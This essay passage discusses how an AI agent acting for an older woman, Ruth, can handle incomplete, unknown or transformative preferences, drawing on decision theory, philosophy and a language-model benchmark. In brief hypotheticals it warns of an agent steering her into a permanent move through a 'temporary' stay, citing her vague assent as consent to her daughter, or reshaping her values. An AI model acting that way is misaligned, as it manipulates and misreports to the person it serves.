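Fagerlin and Schneider recommend a durable power of attorney, a document in which the patient names someone to decide for her. She then makes one familiar choice, whom to trust, instead of many unfamiliar ones. They think this probably also leads to better decisions, because the person she names will know things at the time of the decision that she could not have known in advance.

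In two large American studies, 71 and 78 per cent of patients preferred to leave the final decision about resuscitation to their family and doctor instead of having their own stated preferences followed. A surrogate who departs from an old answer hasn't necessarily failed these patients, so counting how often surrogates guess correctly doesn't fully measure whether they did what the patients asked.

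This is the strongest support in the medical evidence for agreeing beforehand on who decides and leaving the decision until the case arises. Murali and colleagues found no clear evidence that planning conversations make patients' preferences more stable, and they also recommend using these conversations to prepare patients and families to decide when the time comes. But nobody has shown that a trusted person deciding at that point matches the patient's considered wishes more often than a good living will does. Surrogates do badly at this in hypothetical cases, so it would be unwise to assume they do well in real ones, when they are also frightened and tired.

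A better study would follow people who are likely to face a real decision while they can still make it, such as patients with kidney disease who may soon need dialysis. Researchers could randomly assign them to three groups. The first group would say in advance whether they would want dialysis. The second would answer after visiting a dialysis unit and talking to patients there. Researchers would not question the third group beforehand, but would have a relative of each patient and a computer model separately predict the patient's choice.

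When the decision came, the researchers would compare the advance answers and the predictions with what patients chose, then ask the patients six months later whether they still agreed with their choice. The third group would also show what people choose when no earlier question has influenced them. The study would need about 650 people in each group to distinguish a method that is right 68 per cent of the time from one that is right 75 per cent. It would suit decisions like Ruth's about the shared house, which she will probably be conscious to make, but it couldn't reveal what unconscious patients want.

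## Whether an incomplete preference leaves anything to ask about

Ruth could visit her friends, try a carer for a fortnight, read every contract, and still say "I don't know" when her agent asks where she wants to live. She might mean that she hasn't looked into it enough, and facts, examples or a trial could still lead her to a preference. She might mean that she is indifferent and would be equally happy in either home. Or she might have thought it through and found that she neither prefers one home nor considers them equally good. Her preference is then incomplete, and she has no ranking to give an agent that asks for one.

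### The small-improvement test

The agent can check for indifference by making one option slightly better. Suppose Ruth ranks neither her own house nor her friends' house above the other, and the council then improves her house by offering her a free stairlift. If she had valued the two homes exactly equally, she should now prefer her own, so if she still can't choose, she was not indifferent.

R. Duncan Luce published a version of this argument in 1958 and credited it to Howard Raiffa, who also helped develop the concept of the value of information. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry *Incommensurable Values* gives a later example from the philosopher Joseph Raz, in which a person could succeed as either a lawyer or a clarinettist. Neither career seems better than the other, and a slightly better legal career still doesn't seem better than the musical one.

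The test can rule out indifference but not ignorance. A person who hasn't yet worked out which career would suit her won't be swayed by a small pay rise either. Chang (2002), in *The Possibility of Parity*, replies with an example about taste. You taste a cup of coffee and a cup of jasmine tea, and neither tastes better to you. A slightly more fragrant tea would taste better than the first tea, but not than the coffee. You know all there is to know about how the drinks taste to you, so it is hard to see what you could be ignorant of.

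Chang also describes a committee that has read everything two philosophers have written and concludes that neither shows more talent. She limits the committee's judgment to past work because future merit is hard to predict. Ruth can't exclude the future, because she has to choose where to spend the coming years. Her "I don't know" could easily include some ignorance even if her preference is also incomplete.

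### Incomparable, on a par or borderline

Philosophers disagree about what the test shows when ignorance does not explain the result. Raz concludes that the two careers are incomparable, meaning that they cannot be ranked. Chang thinks they can be comparable even if neither is better and they are not equal, a fourth relation she calls being "on a par".

Chang's argument compares the creativity of Mozart and Michelangelo. She imagines a long line of sculptors, each slightly less creative than the last in one respect, from Michelangelo down to a hopeless one she names Talentlessi. Mozart is clearly more creative than Talentlessi, so the two are comparable. Chang finds it implausible that one small change in one respect could make a comparable pair incomparable. If it can't, Mozart is comparable with everyone in the line, including Michelangelo. Yet he is not more creative than Michelangelo,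 less creative, or equally creative. In Ruth's case, the line would run from her friends' house down to a damp basement that she would refuse at once.

Arguments by small steps are risky, because a similar one seems to prove that a man who loses his hairs one at a time never goes bald. John Broome thinks the hard cases arise from the same vagueness. For some men, "he is bald" is neither true nor false, and counting their hairs doesn't settle it. On his view, "better for Ruth" has borderline cases too. Nicolas Espinoza argued in *The small improvement argument* (2008) that the test can't distinguish vagueness from incomparability, since a borderline case can stay borderline after a small improvement.

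Chang answers that we can settle a borderline case of baldness by stipulation and have nothing left to argue about. But if we tossed a coin and declared the friends' house better for Ruth, a real question would remain. In a later essay, Chang insists that we can ask this question without assuming that one home must be better or the two equal. Broome's main argument depends on a principle about comparisons that several critics have attacked with counterexamples.

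The agent can stop pressing Ruth for a ranking without settling this dispute, because on all three accounts she has no definite ranking to report. The accounts differ more over what would justify choosing one of the homes. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Chang holds that a justified choice requires some positive comparison, so Ruth could justifiably choose either home if they were on a par but not if they were incomparable. Amartya Sen requires only that the chosen option be no worse than any other, which would permit either home in both cases. A few philosophers hold that one home must be better or the two exactly equal, even if nobody can find out which. If they are right, the agent's question has a correct answer, but Ruth may be unable to give it.

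### Three homes and two ways of scoring them

Economists usually assume that preferences are complete, meaning that for any two options a person either prefers one or is indifferent. Robert Aumann's 1962 paper *Utility Theory without the Completeness Axiom* showed that much of utility theory works without this assumption. Under his conditions, a utility function can still give each option a number so that whenever the person prefers one option to another, the preferred one gets the higher number. But the numbers also rank options that she leaves unranked, so an agent that sees only the numbers can't tell which of the rankings are hers.

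Later economists avoided this by using a set of functions instead of one. If 𝒰 contains every way of scoring the options that fits what Ruth cares about, then

$$x\succ y\iff u(x)>u(y)\ \text{for every }u\in\mathcal U.$$

Suppose a set of scoring functions fits Ruth's values, with one function giving more weight to independence and another to company. She prefers x to y only if every function gives x the higher score, and she is indifferent if every function scores them equally. If the functions disagree, the options are unranked.

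| Home | Score if independence weighs more | Score if company weighs more |
|---|---|---|
| A: her own house | 8 | 3 |
| B: her friends' house | 4 | 7 |
| C: a care home | 3 | 2 |

Both functions rank the care home last, and a question can confirm this. The agent might ask, "Is there any way of looking at it that puts the care home first?" If Ruth says no, the agent can drop C. If she says she would sleep better with a nurse down the corridor, the agent has missed a function and should add it. But no question about her present ranking will choose between A and B, because the first function ranks her own house higher and the second ranks her friends' house higher.

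A free stairlift might raise A to (8.5, 3.5). B would still score 3.5 points higher on the second function, so the homes would remain unranked. Ruth would prefer her own house only if some improvement raised its second score above 7.

An agent that averages the two scores would instead give A and B 5.5 each and call them equal. The £2,000 stairlift raises A's average to 6, so the agent would then report that Ruth prefers to stay. It would have decided where she lives by treating independence and company as equally important, which she never said they were.

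### Harmless swaps that add up to a loss

Letting Ruth swap one unranked option for another seems reasonable, but two such swaps can leave her worse off on both functions. Suppose she sells her house and moves in with her friends, going from (8, 3) to (4, 7). A year later, a landlord offers her a similar house in her old street, which scores (7, 2) because he can end the lease. This is also unranked against her friends' house, so she may swap again, which takes her from the original (8, 3) to (7, 2). If she could get her old house back for a fee that took half a point off each score, she would gladly pay it, and would end up where she started with less money.

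One reply is that Ruth should take her past choices into account. Broome argues that someone who chooses law over music has also chosen law over any worse career in music. If that is right, when Ruth moved in with her friends, she also turned down any house worse than her own, including the rented one. She may still take it if she now rejects her earlier decision, but she can't consistently stand by both moves. Nien-hê Hsieh adds that some options are only worth having if we stick to them. A person who changes careers every year doesn't succeed in any, and a person who moves every year never gets to know the neighbours.

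In 2023 Elliott Thornley stated a rule of this kind, under which an artificial agent would never choose an option worse than one it had already turned down. Ruth's agent would need an exception. If her friends quarrel and their house falls to (2, 1), the rented house is better on both functions, and refusing it because of a house she no longer owns would be absurd.

Another reply is to keep the status quo. In 1986 Truman Bewley proposed that people with incomplete preferences leave their present position only for something they definitely prefer. Under that rule, Ruth would never have left her own house for her friends', so the sequence could not have started. But the rule makes the result depend on where she begins. If the hospital had sent her to her friends' house to recover, the rule would keep her there. An agent could therefore move her permanently by arranging a "temporary" stay.

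### What the agent can do without a ranking

Some actions suit every admissible ranking. The agent can turn down the care home and repair the leaking roof, since Ruth will need a dry house if she stays and a good price if she sells.

For the choice between A and B, the agent can tell Ruth that the decision is hers to make. Instead of asking "Which do you prefer?", which calls for a ranking, it could say, "You may not have a preference here, and that's all right. Which would you like to do?" Raz and Chang both see such cases as a chance for people to exercise their will. If Ruth chooses her friends' house, the agent should record only that choice. It shouldn't conclude that she now values company above independence and cancel her solitary Sundays.

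If Ruth can't or won't choose, the agent can pick one home for now and keep the other available, when the benefits of keeping it available outweigh the drawbacks. Tossing a coin would also be consistent with her values, though she might reasonably feel that where she lives shouldn't be decided by chance.

An agent can have good reason to choose between two gambles even when it can't rank the homes they lead to. Suppose a coin toss will decide between the two homes, and the agent can choose which side stands for which. If it assigns heads to Ruth's own house, she also gets a £500 grant whichever way the coin lands. If it assigns heads to her friends' house, there is no grant. With half a point for the grant, the first arrangement averages (6.5, 5.5) and the second (6, 5), so the first scores higher on both functions. Yet however the coin falls, Ruth can't say that the home she got is better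 than the one the other arrangement would have given her. Caspar Hare, who raised this puzzle in 2010, thinks she should take the grant.

### A test of when to ask, relax or act

*Ask, Relax, or Act?* (Li, Lin and colleagues, 2026) tested whether language models can tell when a missing preference matters. A model should act if some action is acceptable under every preference or objective that fits the facts. If every possibility allows some action but no single action suits them all, it should ask. If no action meets the requirements, asking about preferences won't help, and the model should propose the smallest permitted change to the requirements.

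In one example, four people are choosing among four apartments and want to protect whoever ends up least satisfied. They compare the worst rank anyone gives each apartment and choose the one whose worst rank is best. With all the rankings known, apartment 1 wins because nobody ranks it below third, while each of the others is somebody's last choice. If the model doesn't know whether the first resident prefers apartment 1 or apartment 3, it should still choose apartment 1, which wins either way. If it doesn't know whether she prefers apartment 1 or apartment 2, it has to ask, because her answer decides which of them wins. If the group also insists on a rent of at most 7,000 and a commute of at most 18 minutes, and no apartment meets both limits, the model should suggest raising one of them.

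The main test had 4,320 such tasks about apartments, meeting times, sharing out objects and matching people in pairs. Li and colleagues paired the tasks so that both had the same kind of gap but only one had a reason to ask or relax. A model that asked about every gap would therefore fail half of the tasks. A program worked out the right decisions, and no language model was used in the marking.

GPT-6 Astra and Claude Sonnet 5 were both good at detecting when something was missing, but worse at recognising when it didn't matter. GPT-6 Astra made the right decision 92.6 per cent of the time, and got both tasks in a pair right 85.6 per cent of the time. Of its 321 errors, 303 were on tasks where it should simply have acted. Claude Sonnet 5 made 551 errors, 468 of them on such tasks.

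The wording of the request also affected their decisions. The researchers tried two more wordings on half the tasks. One specified exactly what the answer had to contain, and the other also asked for evidence, such as the best action under each possible preference.

| Right decisions | Original wording | Exact contents specified | Evidence also required |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 92.6% | 94.6% | 97.6% |
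| Claude Sonnet 5 | 85.7% | 90.6% | 94.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 92.1% | 95.8% | 97.0% |

The change was larger for complete answers, which needed a correct action, question or repair as well as the right decision. Astra's share of complete answers rose from 50.8 to 94.4 per cent once the request specified their contents. The original wording did not always specify the form the marking program required, so the lower figure is partly a result of the test itself.

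Ruth's agent could use the same method and write down the best home under each admissible function before deciding whether to ask her. For A and B, the best home differs between functions, so under the benchmark's rule the agent would ask. This assumes that she can answer. Li and colleagues made each preference task by hiding one comparison from a complete ranking, so their questions always had an answer. The benchmark therefore tests how models handle unknown preferences, not incomplete ones. If Ruth replies "neither, and they're not equal", the benchmark's rule doesn't cover what the agent should do next. Under Sen's rule, the agent could choose either home, because neither is worse than the other.

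### Whether AI agents can represent a hard choice

Wang (2025), in *AI Agents and Hard Choices*, argues that current AI agents can't recognise a case like A and B, because they are built to optimise. Some combine their goals into one weighted score, so they always find one option better or the two equal, however hard the choice is for a person.

Others list every option that can't be improved in one respect without getting worse in another. This doesn't solve the problem, because options on such a list can still be easy to choose between. Wang's example is a choice between preventing the Holocaust and having a piece of cake. Nobody would find this choice hard, but both options stay on the list because the cake is better in one respect. The list also doesn't distinguish unranked options from equal ones.

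The argument works against an agent with a single score, like the one that chose Ruth's home because of a stairlift, but Wang recognises that it doesn't work against every agent a programmer could build. He suggests giving an agent several scoring functions with slightly different weights and counting one option as preferred only if every function ranks it higher. This check takes a few lines of code. The two functions in the table of Ruth's homes rank A and B differently, and still do after the stairlift is added, so an agent that used them this way would pass the small-improvement test.

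Thornley and co-authors went further in 2024 and trained small agents in simple grid worlds to choose at random between shorter and longer runs, and to collect as many coins as they could in the run they chose. The agents behaved as if they had no preference about length, although they clearly preferred more coins to fewer in runs of the same length. Wang could fairly reply that random choice doesn't show that an agent regards two options as unranked, since it might also choose at random between options it ranks equally.

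The set of functions is harder to interpret. An engineer who thinks Ruth has one correct set of weights, but doesn't know what they are, could write down the same two functions. Wang notes that this engineer is describing uncertainty, whereas his own proposal assumes that no single set of weights is correct. The agent should keep asking in the first case and stop in the second, but its calculations could be identical in both, so it can't use them to tell which case it is in. The set of functions also has exact edges, so a tiny change can turn "unranked" into "preferred". Anyone who thinks preferences are vague will doubt that people's values have such edges.

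Wang treats language models separately because he thinks they imitate someone choosing rather than weigh options themselves. In *Preference Reasoning under Indeterminacy in Large Language Models*, Hosseini, Khanna and Wang (2026) gave four models a person's ranking of single items and asked which of two bundles the person would prefer, in cases where the ranking didn't settle it. The models nearly always chose the bundle with the highest-ranked item, even when that was its only item and the other bundle had twenty. They rarely mentioned that this was an assumption. If Ruth had ranked her garden first, such a model might conclude that she would give up company, regular meals and a nurse nearby to keep it.

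When Hosseini and colleagues added "there is not enough information to decide" to a list of answers, the models reported missing rankings more often on some tasks. But Claude Sonnet 4.5 also chose that answer when the rankings were enough to decide. These models date from 2025, and later ones may do better. Their tendency to fill in missing rankings is a practical reason to let an agent answer "unranked" and to provide a way to check that answer.

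### Telling incompleteness from ignorance

Wang doubts that observing choices alone can distinguish an incomplete preference from indifference or uncertainty. Someone who picks Lisbon over Barcelona for a holiday may have preferred it, picked it arbitrarily, or come to prefer it while deciding. Experimenters can learn more by letting people postpone a choice, decline to make it, or leave it to chance.

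In 1992 Amos Tversky and Eldar Shafir asked people to imagine passing a shop with a one-day sale. When the shop offered a popular Sony CD player for $99, 66 per cent said they would buy it and 34 per cent said they would wait. Other people were offered both the Sony and a top-quality Aiwa player for $169. In that group, 27 per cent chose each player and 46 per cent said they would wait. Anyone who would buy the Sony alone has ranked it above waiting, and a second bargain shouldn't reverse that ranking. The results suggest that people delay when they can't choose between good options. But some may have waited to learn more about the players, so the experiment doesn't separate incomplete preferences from ignorance.

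In 2019 Elena Cettolin and Arno Riedl published an experiment that was closer to a small-improvement test. People chose between a bet with known chances and one with unknown chances, or let a random draw decide. As the known bet improved step by step, someone with complete preferences should have been indifferent at one step at most. Many people chose the random draw at several steps. Incomplete preferences would produce this pattern, though some people may have liked the draw because it protected them against the unknown chances.

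In 2022, Kirby Nielsen and Luca Rigotti went further towards ruling out ignorance. They let people say they could not rank two bets and gave them a financial incentive to answer truthfully. About 40 per cent said so at least once, though not often. People were about as likely to say it when they knew the exact chances, so uncertainty about the odds was probably not the reason. When people had to choose, their answers contradicted each other more often. An agent that makes Ruth choose may therefore get a less reliable answer than one that lets her say "neither".

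These were small bets, and a person can know the odds of a bet much better than how she would feel in her friends' kitchen. For Ruth, the best evidence would be whether her uncertainty shrinks as she learns more. Suppose she says she would certainly move if it saved her £10,000 a year and certainly stay if moving cost her £2,000 a year, but can't decide in between. After a month with her friends, the agent asks again. If the range has narrowed to savings of between £3,000 and £4,000, most of her uncertainty came from ignorance, and another visit might narrow it further. If the range hasn't changed, and she can't name anything else she wants to find out, her preference is probably incomplete.

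Ruth may also refuse to name a figure. Raz thought that someone who refused to put a price on a month away from their spouse need not be confused about what either was worth, because refusing such trades can be part of valuing a companion. Ruth may feel the same about the house where she raised her children, so the agent shouldn't infer from her refusal that she needs more information.

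## Whether people can judge outcomes that are remote or unlike anything they know

Ruth can learn how she feels about her friends' kitchen by spending a month with them, but she can't try out what her choices will do to her grandchildren's town in fifty years, or what it will be like to need someone else to wash and dress her. Even if an agent foresees both and describes them to her, she may still have no idea what she thinks of them.

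Suppose Ruth could pay for her repairs and her carer without a loan by selling half her garden to a builder, who would put up twelve flats. Her daughter's family lives in the same town. An agent that takes distant consequences seriously might ask, "Do you accept the effects on your grandchildren's town in fifty years?" Ruth would probably say, "Yes, I suppose so."

### The bandit and the old lady

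The philosopher James Lenman showed how little anyone can know about such effects in *Consequentialism and Cluelessness* (2000). In his example, a bandit raiding a village in ancient Germany spares a pregnant woman in an apparent act of mercy. She is a distant ancestor of Adolf Hitler, who would never have existed if the bandit had killed her. But her death might have led to someone even worse, so we can't conclude that he should have killed her. Lenman was arguing against consequentialism, which judges acts only by their consequences. Greaves (2016) replies in *Cluelessness* that the worry applies more widely, since any plausible moral theory gives consequences some weight.

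Even trivial acts have such effects. Greaves argues that if you stop to help an old lady across the road, you change the timing of the rest of both your journeys and delay other people by a few seconds. Some of those people will conceive a child that day, and the delay is enough to change which child they conceive. What that child does, and whatever follows from it, is then partly a result of your stopping.

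We might hope that these effects fade like ripples on a pond, as J. J. C. Smart thought, but the number of altered lives grows with each generation. We might also hope that the good effects cancel the bad ones. Greaves answers with the mathematics of random walks. If each of n later effects is equally likely to add 1 or subtract 1, independently of the others, the average size of the total is about

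$$\mathbb E|S_n|\approx\sqrt{\frac{2n}{\pi}}.$$

For 10,000 effects, that is about 80. If helping the old lady was worth 1, the combined unseen effects would typically be about 80 times larger, and we couldn't say whether they were good or bad.

Greaves nevertheless thinks that you can help the old lady with a clear conscience. For every story in which helping her leads to a murderous dictator in the twenty-second century, there is an equally plausible story in which not helping her does. You should therefore give the two stories the same probability, so they make no difference to which act has the better expected results, even though the actual effects don't cancel out. Greaves calls cases like this "simple cluelessness."

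Lenman rejects the principle behind this argument, that we should give possibilities equal probabilities when we have no more reason to believe one than another. In its general form, the principle contradicts itself. If a stranger is about to take a book from a shelf you have never seen, the chance that it is red seems to be one in two if the options are "red" and "not red", but much lower if the options are all the colours. Greaves concedes this but argues that a restricted version must still be right, because medical statistics and everyday reasoning about coins depend on something like it. *The Cluelessness Objection Revisited* argues that her distinction between simple and harder cases fails. If so, Lenman's worry would apply to more decisions.

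Ruth's flats are a harder case, even for Greaves. More homes might keep young families in the town and its school open, but they might also overload the drains or encourage the council to allow building in every large garden. These arguments are not symmetrical, and there is no agreed way to weigh a school against a flood. Greaves calls this complex cluelessness, meaning that we have some reasons to think one option's unforeseeable effects would tend to be better, other reasons to think the opposite, and no clear way to compare them.

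Greaves's main example is a charity that distributes mosquito nets. The standard estimate of its benefits counts the deaths it prevents among children under five. But saving children also affects the size of the population for generations, and there are serious arguments about whether that is good or bad. The effects the estimate leaves out could be larger than those it includes. Greaves adds that private decisions, such as which job to take, raise the same problem, even for someone who cares only about their own family. Ruth would therefore still face it if she considered only her grandchildren and ignored the rest of the town.

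### Assent without a judgement

When Ruth said "I suppose so", she accepted "the effects" without knowing what they were. She would have said the same whether the flats were going to save the school or flood the high street, so the agent can't learn from her answer which outcome she prefers. Under the value-of-information formula, the question wastes her time. But the agent may record her answer as consent and tell her daughter years later that Ruth had agreed to the consequences.

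The agent can find out whether a yes reflects a judgement by asking, "What would make you say no?" If Ruth replies, "If the children's street flooded every winter," she has expressed a real preference, and the agent can check the drains. If she can't think of anything, the agent should not treat her yes as a view about the town's future.

Sometimes the agent can show that the distant effects don't matter to the decision. Greaves suggests representing complex cluelessness with a set of probabilities instead of a single one. Suppose the flats will either improve the town by 10 or harm it by 10, on a scale that reflects how much Ruth cares about it, and the evidence supports any probability of improvement between 0.4 and 0.6. The expected effect on the town then lies between −2 and +2. If the sale is worth 3 to Ruth for other reasons, selling is better at every probability in the range, with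 an expected total between 1 and 5. If it is worth only 1, the total is between −1 and 3, and the evidence doesn't settle whether she should sell.

Greaves compares rules for these unsettled cases. A liberal rule permits either choice, and a strict one permits neither. A third leaves it indeterminate which choices are permissible, and she finds this the most promising explanation of why these choices make people so uneasy. If we knew two options were equally good, we could pick one without unease. But she observes that most people take jobs and have children without being paralysed by such uncertainty, and that constant paralysis would be closer to an illness. Ruth's agent shouldn't refuse to act whenever the distant future is unclear, but it should tell her when the forecast is not enough to decide between her options.

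### Becoming a parent

An outcome can also be hard to judge when it is close and almost certain. The philosopher L. A. Paul's best-known example is having a child. People often decide whether to become parents by imagining what it would be like. Paul (2015) argues in *What You Can't Expect When You're Expecting* that a choice made on this basis is not rational, whether the person chooses to have a child or not.

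Her argument combines two claims. The first is that some experiences are epistemically transformative, meaning that you can't know what they are like until you have them. *L. A. Paul on transformative experience and decision theory I* (2014) illustrates this with Vegemite, a salty yeast spread. If you have never eaten it, you don't know how much you would value the taste, so you can't assign that option a value to compare with the others. The second claim is that some experiences are personally transformative, meaning that they change what you care about. 1000-Word Philosophy's *Transformative Experiences* (2025) gives the example of people who loved parties before they had children and now prefer a quiet life. When deciding whether to have children, such a person would not know which values to use, even if she could predict exactly how her evenings would go.

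Not every new experience has this effect. An article from the John Templeton Foundation gives Paul's example of an avocado milkshake, which you can imagine if you have had avocados and milkshakes separately. She thinks parenthood is different, and that even working as a nanny would not prepare you for it.

Ruth has raised children and shared kitchens, so living in her friends' house is more like the milkshake. Depending on someone to wash and dress her could be more like becoming a parent. She might find it humiliating, or she might come to care much less about doing things for herself. White (2014), in *Uncharted Terrain*, gives the novelty of end-of-life circumstances as one reason stable preferences about care are hard to establish.

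### Asking people who have been there

A natural reply to Paul is that Ruth can learn from other people how much she would probably value an experience, without knowing what it is like. If 70 of 100 people like her rate life with daily help at 8 and the other 30 rate it at 2, her estimate should be 0.7 × 8 + 0.3 × 2 = 6.2. Dougherty, Horowitz and Sliwa (2015), in *Expecting the Unexpected*, argue that such estimates are possible, and that what remains of Paul's challenge comes from problems that decision theory already had. Sharadin (2015) adds that what an experience is like for someone depends on its other features and on what that person is like, and people often know a good deal about both.

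This answers much of the worry about Vegemite. An agent could find Ruth a hundred accounts by people of her age and temperament, which few people manage for themselves. But it has to decide who counts as being like her, and people who chose daily help may differ from those who refused it. The people reporting may also have changed their values. Someone who rates her life at 8 after two years of help may have adjusted her standards, and Ruth could reasonably ask whether she would rate that life as highly by her own. The difficulty is greatest with reports from parents, because their love for their children is part of what they are reporting on.

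Katie Steele and Orri Stefánsson (2022), in *Transformative experience, awareness growth and the limits of rational planning*, give a different account of what such people lack. In their view, someone who has never had a child doesn't know what the possible experiences are, let alone which she will have. A new parent might discover a kind of tiredness that still lets her function, or find that her child's sociability affects how much she enjoys company. Steele and Stefánsson call this expansion of her list of possibilities awareness growth.

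They think that she can still choose rationally. She adds a catch-all to her list, an entry for whatever she can't yet describe, and values each outcome by asking how someone exactly like her, but more aware, would judge it. If she isn't sure, she takes an average. Let v(o) be the value she gives an outcome o now, and let each v_i⁺ be a way her more aware self might value it. Then, provided that she expects her probabilities for events to stay the same and nothing else about her to change,

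$$v(o)=\sum_i P(v_i^{+})\,v_i^{+}(o).$$

If Ruth thinks there is a 60 per cent chance that her more aware self would value life with daily help at 5, and a 40 per cent chance that she would value it at 2, she should now value it at 3.8. Past decisions can guide these estimates. The model by Halpern and colleagues gave every surprise the same guessed value, whatever the action, but Steele and Stefánsson let the guess vary with the kind of decision. If some surprises in Ruth's past moves were moderately good and others moderately bad, she needn't expect the worst from another move.

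The formula is harder to apply when the experience also changes her values. Steele and Stefánsson would have her defer only to future selves who are more enlightened. But somebody has to decide whether a Ruth who enjoys being looked after has learned something or just given up, and that can't be decided by taking an average. Leaving the decision to an agent whose company sells care would be risky.

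### When nobody has been there

Their earlier book, *Beyond Uncertainty* (2021), starts from the more general puzzle that people seem to learn which situations are likely to surprise them, even though they can't control which possibilities they are unaware of. This learning works well for moving house, which people do often and whose results they soon see, but less well for planning a town fifty years ahead. Planners can study estates from the 1970s, but they can learn little from them about a town shaped by technologies, laws and weather that nobody has yet experienced.

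According to *The Learning Trap* (dan.pandori, 2026), Anthony DiGiovanni argues in a series of essays on unawareness that we understand long-run consequences too coarsely to compare our options, so concern for everyone's good, now and in the far future, no longer tells us what to do. Critics reply that people who act on their best guesses will do better than people who accept that they can't compare their options. *The Learning Trap* tries to get past this exchange of intuitions by simulating both kinds of agent. A simulation can show how the two policies behave in a world whose outcomes a programmer has defined and can score, but it can't show that the real future is like that world, which is what the two sides disagree about.

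Another proposal, called bracketing, is to base a decision on the consequences we can assess and set aside those we are clueless about. Ruth would decide about the garden by weighing the money, the noise and the loss of her apple trees. Most people probably do something like this already. But if she cares about the town, she should know that her agent left the effect on the town out of the comparison because it couldn't estimate that effect, not because it found the effect to be small.

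### Choosing in order to find out

Paul's answer is that if you can't choose parenthood for what it will be like, you can choose it for revelation, to discover what it is like and who you will become. You can also decide that you would rather not find out. Ruth can answer this kind of question today, because she knows whether she would be curious about a new way of living at 74 or would prefer the one she has.

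*Choosing to be changed* objects to relying on revelation alone. In Paul's own example, someone who had a child only to satisfy her curiosity would be overlooking the child. Steele and Stefánsson treat relying on revelation alone as a last resort, since it replaces everything that might happen with the single fact that it would be a surprise. Curiosity is also no use to Ruth for outcomes she can't avoid. She may need help with washing whether or not she is curious about what it is like.

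### Past, present and future selves

Richard Pettigrew spent a long time deciding whether to adopt a child, and wrote a book about choices that change the values of the person who makes them. In a 2021 article for the blog Open for Debate, he suggests thinking of a person as a group of selves who hold different values at different times. The present self decides for the whole group, but only until a later self takes over. Future selves deserve some weight because they will live with the result, and past selves may deserve some too if they made sacrifices that put the present self where she is.

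Pettigrew's *Choosing for Changing Selves* (2019) turns this into a rule. The person uses her present beliefs about what will happen, but values each outcome by a weighted average of how her past, present and future selves would value it. Suppose Ruth expects that living with her friends would gradually make her more sociable. In the table, "Ruth later" is how she would score each choice after living with it for two years.

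| | Ruth ten years ago | Ruth now | Ruth later | Weights 10/60/30 | Weights 10/40/50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Move in with friends | 3 | 5 | 9 | 6.0 | 6.8 |
| Stay in her house | 8 | 7 | 6 | 6.8 | 6.6 |

She should stay if her present self has 60 per cent of the weight, and move if that share falls to 40 per cent and the difference goes to her later self. Pettigrew admits that the duties between selves leave "a lot of wiggle room" and do not fix the weights. The scores also have to be on the same scale. The entry on transformative experience in the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science compares this with dividing resources between different people, which also involves comparing values across minds that have no access to one another.

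An agent acting for Ruth therefore has to know whose will it is meant to carry out. If it served only Ruth as she is now, it would ignore the woman who will live in the house, but if it served only the later Ruth, it could override her today for the sake of a self that its own choice would help to create. Her later approval couldn't justify the choice if the choice had produced that approval. Pettigrew notes that Paul and Cass Sunstein found the same problem with nudges, which steer people without forbidding any option. A weighted average of the two selves' scores reduces the problem but doesn't remove it. If the agent could raise the later Ruth's score for staying from 6 to 10 by training her to love her routine, that option would gain 1.2 points even if her later self had only 30 per cent of the weight.

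The agent should probably take its instructions from the present Ruth, since only she can give any, and ask her how much weight her later selves should have. Even if she has never heard of Pettigrew, she has made decisions for her future self all her life, whenever she saved money or gave up something she enjoyed for her health. If the agent expects a step to change her, it should say so before she agrees. It should also prefer steps she can reverse, so that the later Ruth can overrule the earlier one.

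### Who forecasts and who values

When the agent can describe an outcome in terms that Ruth already cares about, it can predict what will happen and she can say how much she would like it. Ruth can say how she feels about leaving her daughter £321,000 less, even though she can't compound interest over twenty years. Pettigrew's rule separates the two tasks in a similar way, taking probabilities from the person's present beliefs and values from all her selves.

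Giving Ruth a forecast and asking for her verdict works less well when experts disagree about the forecast. One planner may expect the flats to save the school while another expects them to flood the streets. Reporting only the average would hide the disagreement, and choosing one planner's forecast would largely decide the matter for her. The agent should give her both forecasts, explain what the planners disagree about, and say whether she could find out anything before the sale that would help settle it.

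Even an undisputed forecast must leave most things out, and choosing what to omit requires a judgement about what matters. In Greaves's example, a donor who sees only a charity's estimated number of deaths averted among young children can't apply her own views about population. A related objection to Pettigrew's rule is that its results can depend on how finely someone divides the possible outcomes. He answers that the description should include everything that any of the person's selves cares about, which is a demanding standard for a summary. If the agent reports only what matters to Ruth today, such as her privacy and her garden, it may omit the company that would matter most to her after a year with her friends.

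The division stops working when the outcome would change Ruth's standards. The agent might correctly predict, "In two years you'll be happy with daily help and you won't miss bathing alone." Whether Ruth should welcome or dread this depends on how she regards the change in herself, which she can't learn from the prediction. She could want to become a person who accepts help more easily, or she could ask the agent to protect her independence for as long as possible, knowing that she will eventually stop minding its loss.

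### What Ruth can still answer

Asking her can still help. She can describe her attitude to risk, because she has bought insurance and has chosen between safe and adventurous plans before. The agent might ask, "Would you take a plan that will probably suit you a little better but has a one in ten chance of being much worse?" Her answer applies to the flats, the loan and the shared house without her having to picture any of them in detail. An agent that only compared averages would not take her attitude to risk into account.

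Ruth can also set limits. She can say "Don't do anything that could leave my daughter with a debt" without having a view about the housing market in fifty years. The agent still has to forecast which plans might break the limit, and "could" needs a threshold, since almost anything could conceivably lead to a debt. Ruth can help set that threshold, for instance by saying that a chance of one in a thousand doesn't worry her but one in twenty does.

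Only Ruth can say whose interests she wants her agent to consider. She may want it to consider effects on her grandchildren and on the neighbours who would look out on the flats, but not on house prices across the town. Her answer reduces what the agent has to predict, but it does not allow the agent to harm the people she left out. In the same conversation, she can say how much weight to give her own interests ten years from now.

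Finally, the agent can ask whether to go ahead at all. Instead of asking about the grandchildren's town, it could say, "The planners disagree about what these flats would do, and I don't expect anyone to settle it before you have to decide. Do you still want to sell?" Ruth can answer that because it concerns a decision in front of her and an uncertainty she can understand. The agent should add that refusing has distant effects too, since the builder may put the flats on the field behind the school instead.
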